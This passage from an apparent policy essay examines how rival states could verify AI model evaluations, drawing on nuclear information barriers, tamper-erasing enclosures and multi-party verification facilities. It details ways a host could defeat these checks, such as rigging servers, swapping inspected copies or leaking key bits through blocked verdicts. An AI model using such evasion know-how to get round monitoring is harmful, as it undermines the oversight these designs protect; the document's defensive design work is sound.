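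Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing how much information can leave a trusted data centre and staffing it with people who have little contact with the outside. These measures depend more on political will than on new technology, so they could be in place sooner than better chips. They suit a test that reports a short verdict, but make it harder to run one that publishes detailed logs.

### What happens on an alarm

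An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it protects the weights best if it erases everything immediately. But this would also erase the contents of memory, which may be the best evidence of what the intruder was doing. Those contents could show whether someone had replaced the test program or altered the answers. They also include the weights, so preserving them as evidence could expose the weights to theft.

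Erasing everything also gives the host an easy way to end a test. If it expects a result it won't like, it can have a technician bump the enclosure and call it an accident. If the developer built the enclosure, it could also end a test by setting the alarm to go off when the model is doing badly.

A designer can build a device that destroys its keys without destroying the evidence of tampering. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* describes this for hardware security modules, sealed devices like the ones banks use for payment keys. After tampering, the module can destroy its keys and still keep a log entry recording the event. In some cases the owner then has to restore the keys from a backup, which a developer state could keep at home.

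Microchip's *Zeroization* describes a chip that proves it has erased its data. If someone cuts the power during the erasure, the chip resumes and finishes it on restarting. The chip then issues a certificate containing its serial number, a hash of the erased memory and a nonce (a fresh random number) from the user. An enclosure for an AI server would have to do the same for terabytes of memory spread across many chips.

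The enclave could also send out evidence before any alarm. If it published a hash of the model's answers after every 50 questions, an alarm at question 830 would destroy the evidence for only the last 30. Even if the alarm erased the answers along with the weights, the developer could run the model again at home with the agreed seed and settings and show answers that matched the published hashes.

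The alarm log should record which sensor went off and when, but no memory contents. The relying state would then know that someone had interfered, though perhaps not who or why. It would lose some evidence this way, but preserving the memory would risk losing the weights permanently.

### Two kinds of confidence in nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has involved a similar conflict for decades. An inspecting state may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host dismantles it, but a full radiation measurement would reveal the host's weapon design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, which takes in the secret measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as whether the amount of plutonium is above a threshold.

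MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, separate the confidence that each side needs:

- **Certification** is the process by which the host satisfies itself that the equipment won't release its secrets.
- **Authentication** is the process by which the inspecting state gains confidence that the reading "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item".

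In an AI evaluation, certification would assure the developer that the weights stay secret, and authentication would assure the relying state that the score is true.

Authentication is much easier when the data isn't secret. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, for two states that expect each other to cheat. Every participant can read all the data and adds its own authentication to it, and each has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the participants conspire, so a third state can trust the data too.

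An evaluation could use this method for its final report. The host, the developer and the relying states would each supply a device that signs the score, and a report would be valid only with every signature. This wouldn't expose the weights, because the score is meant to be public. But Simmons assumes that the sensor works and deals only with later forgery or alteration of its data. In an AI evaluation, the computer that runs the model takes the place of the sensor, and the weights have to stay secret inside it.

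### Whether secrecy ranks above truth

MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host demands "total" confidence in certification, while the inspecting state asks only for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. This could suggest that arms-control practice ranks secrecy above truth, and that an AI agreement should do the same. They give two reasons against reading it that way:

- Most treaties are reciprocal. A host that takes unfair advantage today will be the inspecting state on the next visit, and the other side can respond in kind.
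- Either side can veto the equipment. If a design doesn't satisfy the inspecting state, the two sides won't use it, so the needs of both count equally.

Reciprocity is weaker for AI while one side's models are well ahead, because that side has less to gain from stealing in return. The veto applies as long as a relying state is free to reject the result. MacArthur and colleagues limit their argument to states that are committed to the treaty, which is a generous assumption for a host that might attack the enclave.

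Both kinds of confidence call for mostly the same equipment. MacArthur and colleagues list design principles for each side, such as simplicity, few functions, full documentation and parts that both sides can inspect, and almost all of them appear on both lists. Neither side accepts a part from the other that it doesn't fully understand (a "black box"). An AI server fails this requirement because much of the software inside an NVIDIA GPU is available only in compiled form.

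### Who builds the equipment and who has it last

Even if both sides agree on a design, they must still settle who handles the equipment last. Each side wants the final private inspection, because the other could tamper with the equipment after an earlier one. In the slides they presented with the paper, MacArthur and colleagues wrote "Can't both have it last" and added that neither side wants the other to build the equipment.

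Buying a commercial server doesn't avoid this. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that whoever last had sole control of a device counts as its provider, even if the device came from a shop. A server that a host state bought from an American manufacturer and stored overnight is therefore the host's equipment.

MacArthur and colleagues propose six steps:

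1. The two sides develop the measuring system together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspecting state randomly chooses one copy for the inspection and at least one to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspecting state examines its copy at home.
5. The two sides test the chosen system together at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

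The host is the last to handle the chosen copy in private, but it doesn't know in advance which copy will be chosen. The inspecting state can examine the other copy however it likes, even if doing so destroys it.

Random selection makes cheating risky but not impossible. Suppose the host prepares five servers and rigs two. The inspecting state uses one and takes another home. The chance that it uses a rigged server and takes home an honest one is:

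2/5 × 3/4 = 30 percent

The host would have a 40 percent chance of getting caught, assuming the examination finds the tampering. If there are ten servers and the inspecting state takes home four, the host's best chance of success falls to about 11 percent. At $30,000 per GPU, the GPUs for ten eight-GPU servers would cost $2.4 million, which two governments could easily afford.

The inspectors have to take home an unused copy because the host won't release one that has handled secrets. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions*, assume that such equipment may not leave the country and that the inspecting state may not examine it. They also describe how a host could cheat during the selection, by swapping the chosen copy while a fire alarm or a birthday cake distracts the inspectors, or by making one copy more convenient to choose when time is short. They recommend sealing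 each copy as soon as the inspectors choose it. Drawing the copy's number from a joint random process would prevent the host from steering the choice, but not from swapping the copy afterwards.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood. Step 5 is hard for warheads because a realistic test needs several kilograms of nuclear material that the host controls. It is easier for AI because the two sides can run a public model. However, a careful host would not tamper with that run.

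A newer proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), divides the equipment between the two sides instead of choosing between complete copies. The host supplies the hardware that processes the secret data, and the inspecting state supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each side also provides its own hardware for receiving the result. The host can then be confident that the hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspecting state can be confident that the program calculates the right answer.

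The AI equivalent would be a server from the developer state running a test program from the relying state. The developer would still have to check the program for hidden leaks. The relying state would have to trust a machine much more complicated than a radiation detector to run its program correctly.

### When the host does not own the secret

In a warhead inspection, the host owns both the building and the secret. The inspecting state might steal the secret and the host might falsify the reading, so each side can defend itself against one threat. The same is true when an AI model is tested in its developer's own country, but not when it is tested in a rival's country, where the host owns the building and the developer owns the weights.

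| | Warhead inspection | AI test in the developer's country | AI test in a rival's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the building | The host | The developer's state | The rival |
| Whose secret it is | The host's | The developer's | The developer's |
| Who might steal it | The inspecting state | The relying state | The rival |
| Who might falsify the result from the building | The host | The developer's state | The rival |

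The six steps achieve different things in an AI evaluation than in a nuclear inspection. In a nuclear inspection, giving the host the last private access protects the secret, and random selection limits how much that access can compromise the reading. But a rival state with the last private access to an AI server could use it to prepare both to steal the weights and to make the model falsely fail the evaluation.

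If the developer state had the last access instead, it could rig the server to produce a false pass, so the rival would not accept that arrangement. The two states could inspect the server together and seal it, but the rival would still control the building after the inspectors left. Unless guards from both sides stayed until the evaluation ended, the rival would be the last to have sole control of the server.

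### Letting each side trust only its own processor

Much of this conflict comes from requiring both sides to trust the same computer. Cankaya (2026) drops that requirement in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on monitoring whole data centres under an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. Cankaya argues against trying to build a complex processor that both sides would trust, because nuclear researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades without getting beyond very simple chips.

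Cankaya's design starts from published hashes of a data centre's network traffic. The other side picks some of the hashes at random, and the matching data goes into a small, isolated facility inside the owner's data centre. The facility contains at least three sets of processors from different supply chains, including one that the owner trusts, one that the other side trusts and one that a third party trusts.

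1. Optical splitters give each set of processors the same data.
2. Each set checks the data against the hashes and repeats the AI computation separately.
3. Each set decides whether the computation followed the rules.
4. The sets compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
5. The agreed verdict goes to both sides at the same time.

A processor could try to hide data in the exact timing or colour of its light signals. The owner's equipment therefore converts the signals to electricity and back to light, then sends them on at a different time. Another splitter returns a copy to the original processor, which can confirm that the owner hasn't altered the verdict.

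Both sides have to trust only simple analogue parts, such as the splitters and the devices that let light travel in only one direction. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The processors that each side trusts can be simple too. A small device holds the claimed answer and sends only the question to a fast commercial AI chip. The chip runs the model and returns its answer, which the small device compares with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't copy the claimed answer because it never receives that answer.

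This design avoids much of the trade-off in the site example. If there are three independent sets of processors and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each, the chance that all three agree on a false verdict is still 0.001. All three sets hold the secret data, and the chance that the attacker breaks at least one is still 0.27. But a broken set can't send the data out without getting past the comparison, the owner's equipment and the guards. Yin and colleagues' firewall works on the same principle, and Cankaya adds physical protection.

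### What the design leaves open

A broken processor can still leak information by deliberately disagreeing, which stops the verdict from leaving. Cankaya counts each such event as one bit and says the two sides need to agree on a limit for these faults. The limit should be strict if the facility releases many verdicts, because the pattern of faults also carries information. If the facility released a separate verdict on each of 1,000 answers, a processor could encode a 256-bit key by choosing which 44 verdicts to block. Releasing one verdict at the end of the test would avoid this. Cankaya keeps even the encrypted data inside the owner's facility, so a thief with the key would have no file to decrypt.

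Cankaya's paper names several other gaps:

- **Blame.** A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The two sides need a procedure for finding out which, and the paper doesn't provide one.
- **Installation.** Each side has to get its processors into the facility without the other tampering with them.
- **Power.** Power cables can carry hidden signals, and Cankaya leaves open how to supply the facility securely.
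- **Number of facilities.** Each additional one is another place that could leak, which is the site problem again. Cankaya thinks leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter, but a facility might take up only three server racks, so it would be practical to guard it very heavily.

Readers of the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that frequent false alarms would lead inspectors to ignore warnings, and that cheating could go unnoticed among them. This is a serious problem when software has to judge whether millions of ordinary requests broke a rule. An evaluation should produce fewer ambiguous alarms, because its questions are fixed and its answers can be compared exactly. Another reader doubted that companies could keep all their software reproducible, but accepted after Cankaya's reply that this was less of a burden for running models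 than for training them. The objection that a state could use secret data centres matters for a ban on training, but hardly at all for the score of one test.

The main obstacle to using the design for a rival-hosted evaluation is its assumption that the party that owns the hardware also owns the secrets. Every set of processors, including the one the other side supplied, has to work on the unencrypted weights. This is safe for the owner because the other side's processors are locked in the owner's building, where the other side can't open them. If the building were in Beijing and the model were American, China's own processors would hold the unencrypted weights on Chinese territory. China could read the weights directly from those processors, and comparing the verdicts would not stop it.

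The developer state would therefore have to host the facility. The rival would send its processors to Virginia, for example, and receive only the agreed verdict. The rival would then need inspectors and seals to make sure the Americans did not tamper with the processors.

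## Deciding which threat governs the design

A threat governs a design if the designer first sets a minimum level of protection against it and does not lower that level to reduce the other threat. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking each site. If theft governs and the two states will accept at most a 15 percent chance of losing the weights, they can use only one site, which leaves a 10 percent chance of a false result. If falsification governs and they will accept at most a 2 percent chance of a false result, they need two sites, which raises the chance of theft to 19 percent.

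The choice depends on how much harm each threat would do and on whether fear of getting caught would stop the host from trying. That fear is much more likely to deter the host from falsifying results than from stealing weights.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have traditionally designed for one of two opponents. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, add a third, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They believe many parties in business, politics and diplomacy behave this way. They measure protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum chance that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

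Protection against a covert adversary requires much less computation than protection against a malicious one. In one protocol for covert adversaries, two parties calculate a joint result from private data, and one of them prepares an encrypted program that it could rig. It therefore prepares two copies, and the other party picks one at random to open and check. A party that rigs one copy has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance is 90 percent. The check happens before the party that prepared the copies sends the keys for its own data, so opening them reveals nothing secret.

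Cankaya applies this idea to rival states that monitor each other's AI computing. An openly hostile state can attack as often as it likes, but a covert one fails if the other side catches it even once. The defender can therefore deter a covert state by adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

That reasoning is weaker when the cheat is after a secret. Two of Aumann and Lindell's definitions of security differ only in whether a cheat that is caught still learns the other parties' secrets. Under the stricter definition it learns nothing, so certain detection would give full protection. Under the other, even if detection were certain, a party that didn't mind the penalty could still learn every secret.

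### When detection deters

As before, G is what the host gains by cheating and L is the penalty if it is caught. Let d be the chance of being caught, and suppose for now that the attack always works.

A thief keeps the copy whether or not anyone finds out, so its expected profit is G − dL. Detection deters it only if:

dL > G

A forger loses the gain if the other states correct the result in time. Its expected profit is (1 − d)G − dL, so detection deters it if:

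d > G ÷ (G + L)

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives the same two conditions for fraud in supply chains, where a buyer may have paid for a counterfeit part before anyone notices. Cochinescu recommends setting penalties on the assumption that the cheat keeps the gain.

The numbers below are illustrations, with G fixed at 10.

| Penalty L | Chance of detection needed to deter theft | Chance needed to deter falsification |
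|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With a penalty of 5, even certain detection would not deter a thief, who would still keep something worth 10. The same penalty deters a forger, who loses the gain if caught, once the chance of detection exceeds 67 percent. A penalty of 50 deters both at almost the same chance of detection. Whether the gain survives detection therefore matters most when penalties are small.

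The table understates the difference, because theft is also harder to detect. If the chance of detecting it were 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter theft. Any penalty above 0.42 would deter a false result that a re-run check would expose 96 percent of the time. A forger also has to cheat again for each new model, while a thief can stop after one success. If each false result has a 30 percent chance of exposure, the chance that five in a row go undetected is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

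Making theft fail is more promising than detecting it. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the condition for deterring a thief becomes:

dL > sG

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 5 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the chance that an attack succeeds, s, has to be below 5 percent to deter the state from trying. Guards, sealed servers and lists of approved machines all reduce s. But Cankaya notes that a state can rehearse on replicas and attempt only the attacks that worked, so the designer should assume a higher s than for an unrehearsed attack.

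The developer should do as much of the checking as possible before releasing the key. If inspectors find an interposer before the release, the host has gained nothing and faces the same condition as a forger. The same is true if an enclosure erases the key before an intruder can read it. If inspectors find the interposer an hour after the release, the host may already have the weights.

### False results that pay before anyone corrects them

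A false result can also leave the host with a lasting gain. If a company sells a model for six weeks before the relying state exposes a false pass, it keeps six weeks of revenue. Let r be the fraction of the gain that survives detection. Falsification is then deterred if:

d > G ÷ ((1 − r)G + L)

Setting r to 1 gives the thief's condition, and setting it to 0 gives the forger's. Detection can deter the host only if the penalty, L, is greater than rG, the part of the gain that the host keeps after being caught. With G at 10 and L at 5, an 80 percent chance of detection deters a host that keeps a quarter of the gain. If the host keeps half, even certain detection does not deter it.

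Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of this problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development. Either can secretly resume, and the other can respond only if it finds out before it loses its lead. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and both start racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of timely discovery satisfies:

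3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5

This gives p ≈ 0.32, so a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country with exactly these payoffs. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and a developer state that misjudged what its weights were worth to the host would find out only after losing them. The developer state should therefore set a limit on the chance that a theft succeeds rather than rely on an estimate of the host's motives.

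Gan treats discoveries as random events that happen at a steady rate m. The chance of at least one within a time w is:

d = 1 − e^(−mw)

Evaluators could use this to set a waiting period between a pass and the model's release. If checks take two weeks on average to expose a false pass, m is 0.5 per week. Waiting two weeks then gives a 63 percent chance of exposing it before release, just short of the 67 percent needed when L is 5. Waiting six weeks raises the chance to 95 percent. Because a six-week wait would also delay honest developers, the agreement might require it only for models that score close to the limit or would be hard to recall.

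### Whether anyone would impose the penalty

Both conditions depend on L, which nobody has yet specified for an AI evaluation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, but it goes only as far as detecting a violation and does not address what response would deter one. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared benefits, and cyber or military attacks. Most of these also hurt the state that imposes them.

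A penalty deters only if the host believes that the other side would carry it out. In Gan's example the threat is believable, because a country that finds its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by continuing to wait. The threat to cancel a false score and repeat the test is similarly believable, because it gives the relying state the information it wanted. Sanctions after a theft would not bring back the weights and would reduce the developer state's own trade, so the host might reasonably expect that state to protest and then negotiate rather than impose them.

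Writing some consequences into the agreement would help. Harack and colleagues suggest that if monitored computing equipment sealed by both sides loses contact for more than a set number of seconds, this could automatically require a new inspection. An evaluation agreement could similarly suspend all tests at a site after a confirmed break-in, without a new political decision.

For now, L is probably small. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no US institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of leading models. It would therefore be unclear who should declare a violation, let alone punish it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two countries' AI dialogue should remain a modest exchange of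 technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. If governments take that advice, a host caught cheating would risk little more than embarrassment, which is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

### Alarms that may be false

Because a fault can look like cheating, a state caught cheating can claim it had a fault. If other states accept every such excuse, a cheat faces little penalty when caught. If they treat every error as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya gives the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

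Aumann and Lindell avoid the problem by requiring that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, they write, a cheat could blame an anomaly in the protocol. Real hardware can't meet that standard completely, so some of the penalty is lost. Suppose investigators can prove that cheating was deliberate in only a fraction a of the cases they detect. The effective penalty is then aL. If the states still correct a doubtful result, the forger loses its gain even when nobody can prove intent. With G at 10 and L at 50:

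| Detected cases that investigators can prove | Detection needed to deter theft | Detection needed to deter falsification |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 20% | Impossible | 0.50 |

Doubt therefore weakens deterrence much more for theft than for falsification. It also suggests a practical rule of repeating a doubtful test without first deciding who was to blame. The states can investigate separately, and the host gains nothing by prolonging the argument.

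False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose one host in 20 cheats, and a check catches 96 percent of cheats but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of honest tests. Only about half of the alarms then come from cheats. If the states run a second, independent check with the same error rates and act only when both raise an alarm, about 95 percent of the remaining alarms are real. The second check has to use different software as well as different hardware, because a bug in shared software would trigger false alarms in both.

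Known failure rates can also make an excuse less believable. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most about 30 temporary errors per billion hours of operation for each memory device. Even in a server with 1,000 memory devices, the chance of such an error during a 24-hour test would be under 0.1 percent. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, so the two states should measure the rate on their own machines before the first evaluation. A host that then blamed random memory errors three times in a year would be hard to believe.

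Crashes need a separate rule. Aumann and Lindell suggest that each party save its progress to disk before sending a message, so that it can resume after a crash. They would regard an irreversible failure at the critical moment as highly suspicious. In an evaluation, each restart is a risk because the developer has to release the key again, which gives the host another chance to steal it. The agreement should limit restarts and require the test to move elsewhere once the host has used them up.

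When the evidence is less clear, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses. The checking state would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or people involved, then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. They also recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in earlier arms control, to resolve ambiguities before they become political disputes.

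This approach suits a disputed score, which the states can keep provisional while they talk, but it is too slow for a suspected theft. If guards find a server cabinet open during a test, the developer has to cut the power and erase the weights before anyone knows why it was open. The developer can also withhold further keys from that host without proof of guilt. Gan leaves false findings out of the model, but acknowledges that they could make agreements harder to sustain.

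### The case for putting theft first

A theft needs to succeed only once, leaves the score correct and can't be undone. The developer state also has to agree to the test, and will do so only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. If an evaluation is worth 2 units to the developer state and losing the weights would be a loss of 100 units, it will refuse whenever it puts the chance of theft above 2 percent, and the relying state will have no result.

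Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman that uses the same tradeoff to explain why arms control in general is rare. On this view, protecting the weights comes first, because states that expect to lose their weights won't agree to evaluations, and there will be no results to falsify.

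Much of this argument assumes that the weights have to be moved, so it is strong when a rival state hosts the test but much weaker when the developer's own state does.

### The case for putting falsification first

States would use enclave evaluations because they want a true result. Scher and Thiergart suggest that evaluations could slow an AI race by reassuring each country that the other is keeping to an agreed pace. They say a developer's own reported scores provide very little confidence. A score that the host can falsify is hardly better, even if the weights are safe from theft, and it may be worse if governments relax because of it.

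Some of the damage from a false pass is also permanent. If a model that should have failed helps someone carry out a major cyberattack, correcting the score won't reverse the attack. The victims may live in countries that had no part in the test. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies may be able to infer a deployed model's capabilities from its economic effects. Its use in cyber operations or AI development, two of the uses a rival would worry about most, would be harder to see.

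Stolen weights lose value as open models catch up, and The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) puts the usual lag at only a few months. This is a good reason not to treat every set of weights as a permanent state secret, but the theft of a new model can still do harm, because a model is most useful for attacking systems in its first few months, before anyone has defended them against it.

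### The case for ranking neither

A host that extracts a single attestation key can use it to steal weights or to falsify results, so much of the security work is the same whichever threat governs the design. Each side can also veto the arrangement, the developer state by withholding the weights and the relying state by ignoring the result.

In Gan's mathematical model of this double veto, the two countries need enough monitoring to deter whichever is harder to deter, at a cost acceptable to whichever has less to gain from the agreement. If either condition fails, both countries go back to racing. Nuclear practice doesn't settle which threat matters more either, since the researchers who described hosts' demand for "total" confidence in secrecy also warned against taking this to mean that secrecy matters more than truth.

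This is right about the politics and describes most of a designer's work. Reproducible software, inspected machines and up-to-date firmware help both sides. But someone still has to decide whether to add a second site and whether an alarm should erase the evidence. Each side's veto sets a minimum requirement, and sometimes no design meets both. The designer then needs to know which requirement to hold fixed while changing the rest of the arrangement, including the host.

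A reasonable rule is to hold fixed the requirement against the threat that detection can't deter, provided that the harm would be serious. Detection and correction can then deal with the other threat. The answer depends on who hosts the test and whether the weights are secret:

| Arrangement | Would a theft pay even if detected? | Would a false result pay even if detected? | Governing threat |
|---|---|---|---|
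| A rival hosts a closed frontier model | Yes | Only until a second test | Theft |
| The developer's state hosts, and a rival relies on the result | The host has no reason to steal the weights | Yes, if the model is released before the correction | Falsification |
| The weights are already public | There are no secret weights to steal | Only until another state repeats the test | Falsification |

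### A rival hosts a closed frontier model

Theft should govern the design here. If the agreement guarantees a prompt second test, a falsified failing result gains the host a few weeks' delay at most, while a stolen copy of the weights could be worth months of progress.

The design should therefore use one site and expose the weights as little as possible. The developer state supplies the servers, both sides inspect them, and guards from both sides stay until the weights are erased. The developer releases the key only after the last inspection. The enclave outputs a short verdict and hashes of the answers, and an alarm erases the weights immediately, even if this destroys some evidence. To protect the result, the two sides commit to the questions, the weights and the seed before the test. The developer can later challenge a false fail with a re-run, or with zero-knowledge proofs if the test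 uses short answers.

Even this design may not reduce the chance of theft enough. Current enclaves don't resist a host with physical access, and nobody has demonstrated a sealed enclosure that protects an AI server from such a host. The developer state should therefore refuse to send its best model, and the two sides should look for a different host. Harack and colleagues propose one option, a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The developer's own facility publishes commitments while the model runs. The developer later reveals the data inside the neutral site, which checks it against the commitments, runs the other side's secret tests and then verifiably deletes everything.

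Several changes could make falsification the greater concern:

- The host catches up. If it already has a model about as good, it might still be willing to steal the weights, but the developer would lose little.
- A false fail has consequences that a second test can't reverse, such as a permanent ban or a military response.
- Hardware improves enough that a break-in almost always fails, or destroys the key before the intruder can read it.

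An older model may satisfy the first condition today. The two states could start by testing a model that the host can already match, which would let them practise the procedure at little risk.

### The developer's state hosts and a rival relies on the result

If the United States tests an American model in Virginia and China has to act on the result, falsification governs the design. The American government and the company would both gain from a false pass, so neither is likely to expose one.

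The main difficulty is giving China a real chance of detecting a lie. If the United States would gain 10 from lying, a 20 percent chance of detection deters it only with a penalty above 40. A 96 percent chance requires almost no penalty, but only if China can have answers re-run on machines the United States does not control. Cankaya's isolated facility could allow this by having Chinese processors repeat the computation inside the American building. China should also help choose the server at random, keep its own inspectors there, and insist that the answers and logs be preserved if an alarm goes off. A missing result should count as a fail.

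Stored evidence gives the relying state more time to find a lie. In Cankaya's design, the host keeps its records, and the relying state can demand to check any part of them later, perhaps with better software. A host that falsified a result would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. But if the lie were found two years after the model's release, the model would already have been in use for that long, so the most important checks have to finish before release.

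People who know the true score are another source of detection. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the checking state, where they can talk in private. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their employer couldn't tell who had reported something. If 30 people knew the real score and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be:

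1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

The figure is only illustrative, because a government could limit knowledge of the true score to a few loyal officials, and colleagues' decisions to speak are rarely independent. But this method needs no secure chip, and it works against the kind of collusion between company and government that is hardest to expose with technical checks.

Theft would become the governing threat again if the checks gave the rival access to the weights. This could happen if China demanded a second run on its own territory, or if its inspectors could connect equipment to the server unsupervised. The developer state should allow very detailed checks inside the building but tightly limit what leaves it. If the result were only advisory, a false pass would matter less, and the two states might reasonably settle for a simpler arrangement.

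### An open-weight model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, only falsification remains a threat. Each state can download the model, confirm that the hash matches and run the agreed test on its own hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest using a version of the model that calculates with integers, which removes most rounding differences and makes the two sets of answers easy to compare. If the states get different scores, they can find the first answer that differs and work out why.

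An enclave is then useful mainly for keeping the test questions secret. If the questions can be public, the states don't need one. They are more likely to disagree about which tests to use, as the dispute over DeepSeek showed, and better hardware won't resolve that.

Before publication, however, an open-weight model is as secret as a closed one. A state might want to test it then, because nobody can recall the copies once it is published. The Wire China's article describes both governments as unwilling to give up open models but worried about their risks. Theft is most valuable when the test finds a dangerous model, because the developer may then never publish it, and the thief has a model that nobody else can get. If the model passes and its developer publishes it two weeks later, the thief gains only two weeks of early access.

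A false pass just before a model's weights are published cannot be undone. It would give everyone access to a dangerous model, while a theft would give access to one state. A second test site is worth adding when a false result would do more harm than a theft, which is probably true of a model about to be published. The developer's own state should host the first test and a country that both sides accept should host the second, with publication delayed until the two results agree. If the model fails, both sites should erase their copies of the weights at once, and the developer should then protect the weights like those of any closed model.
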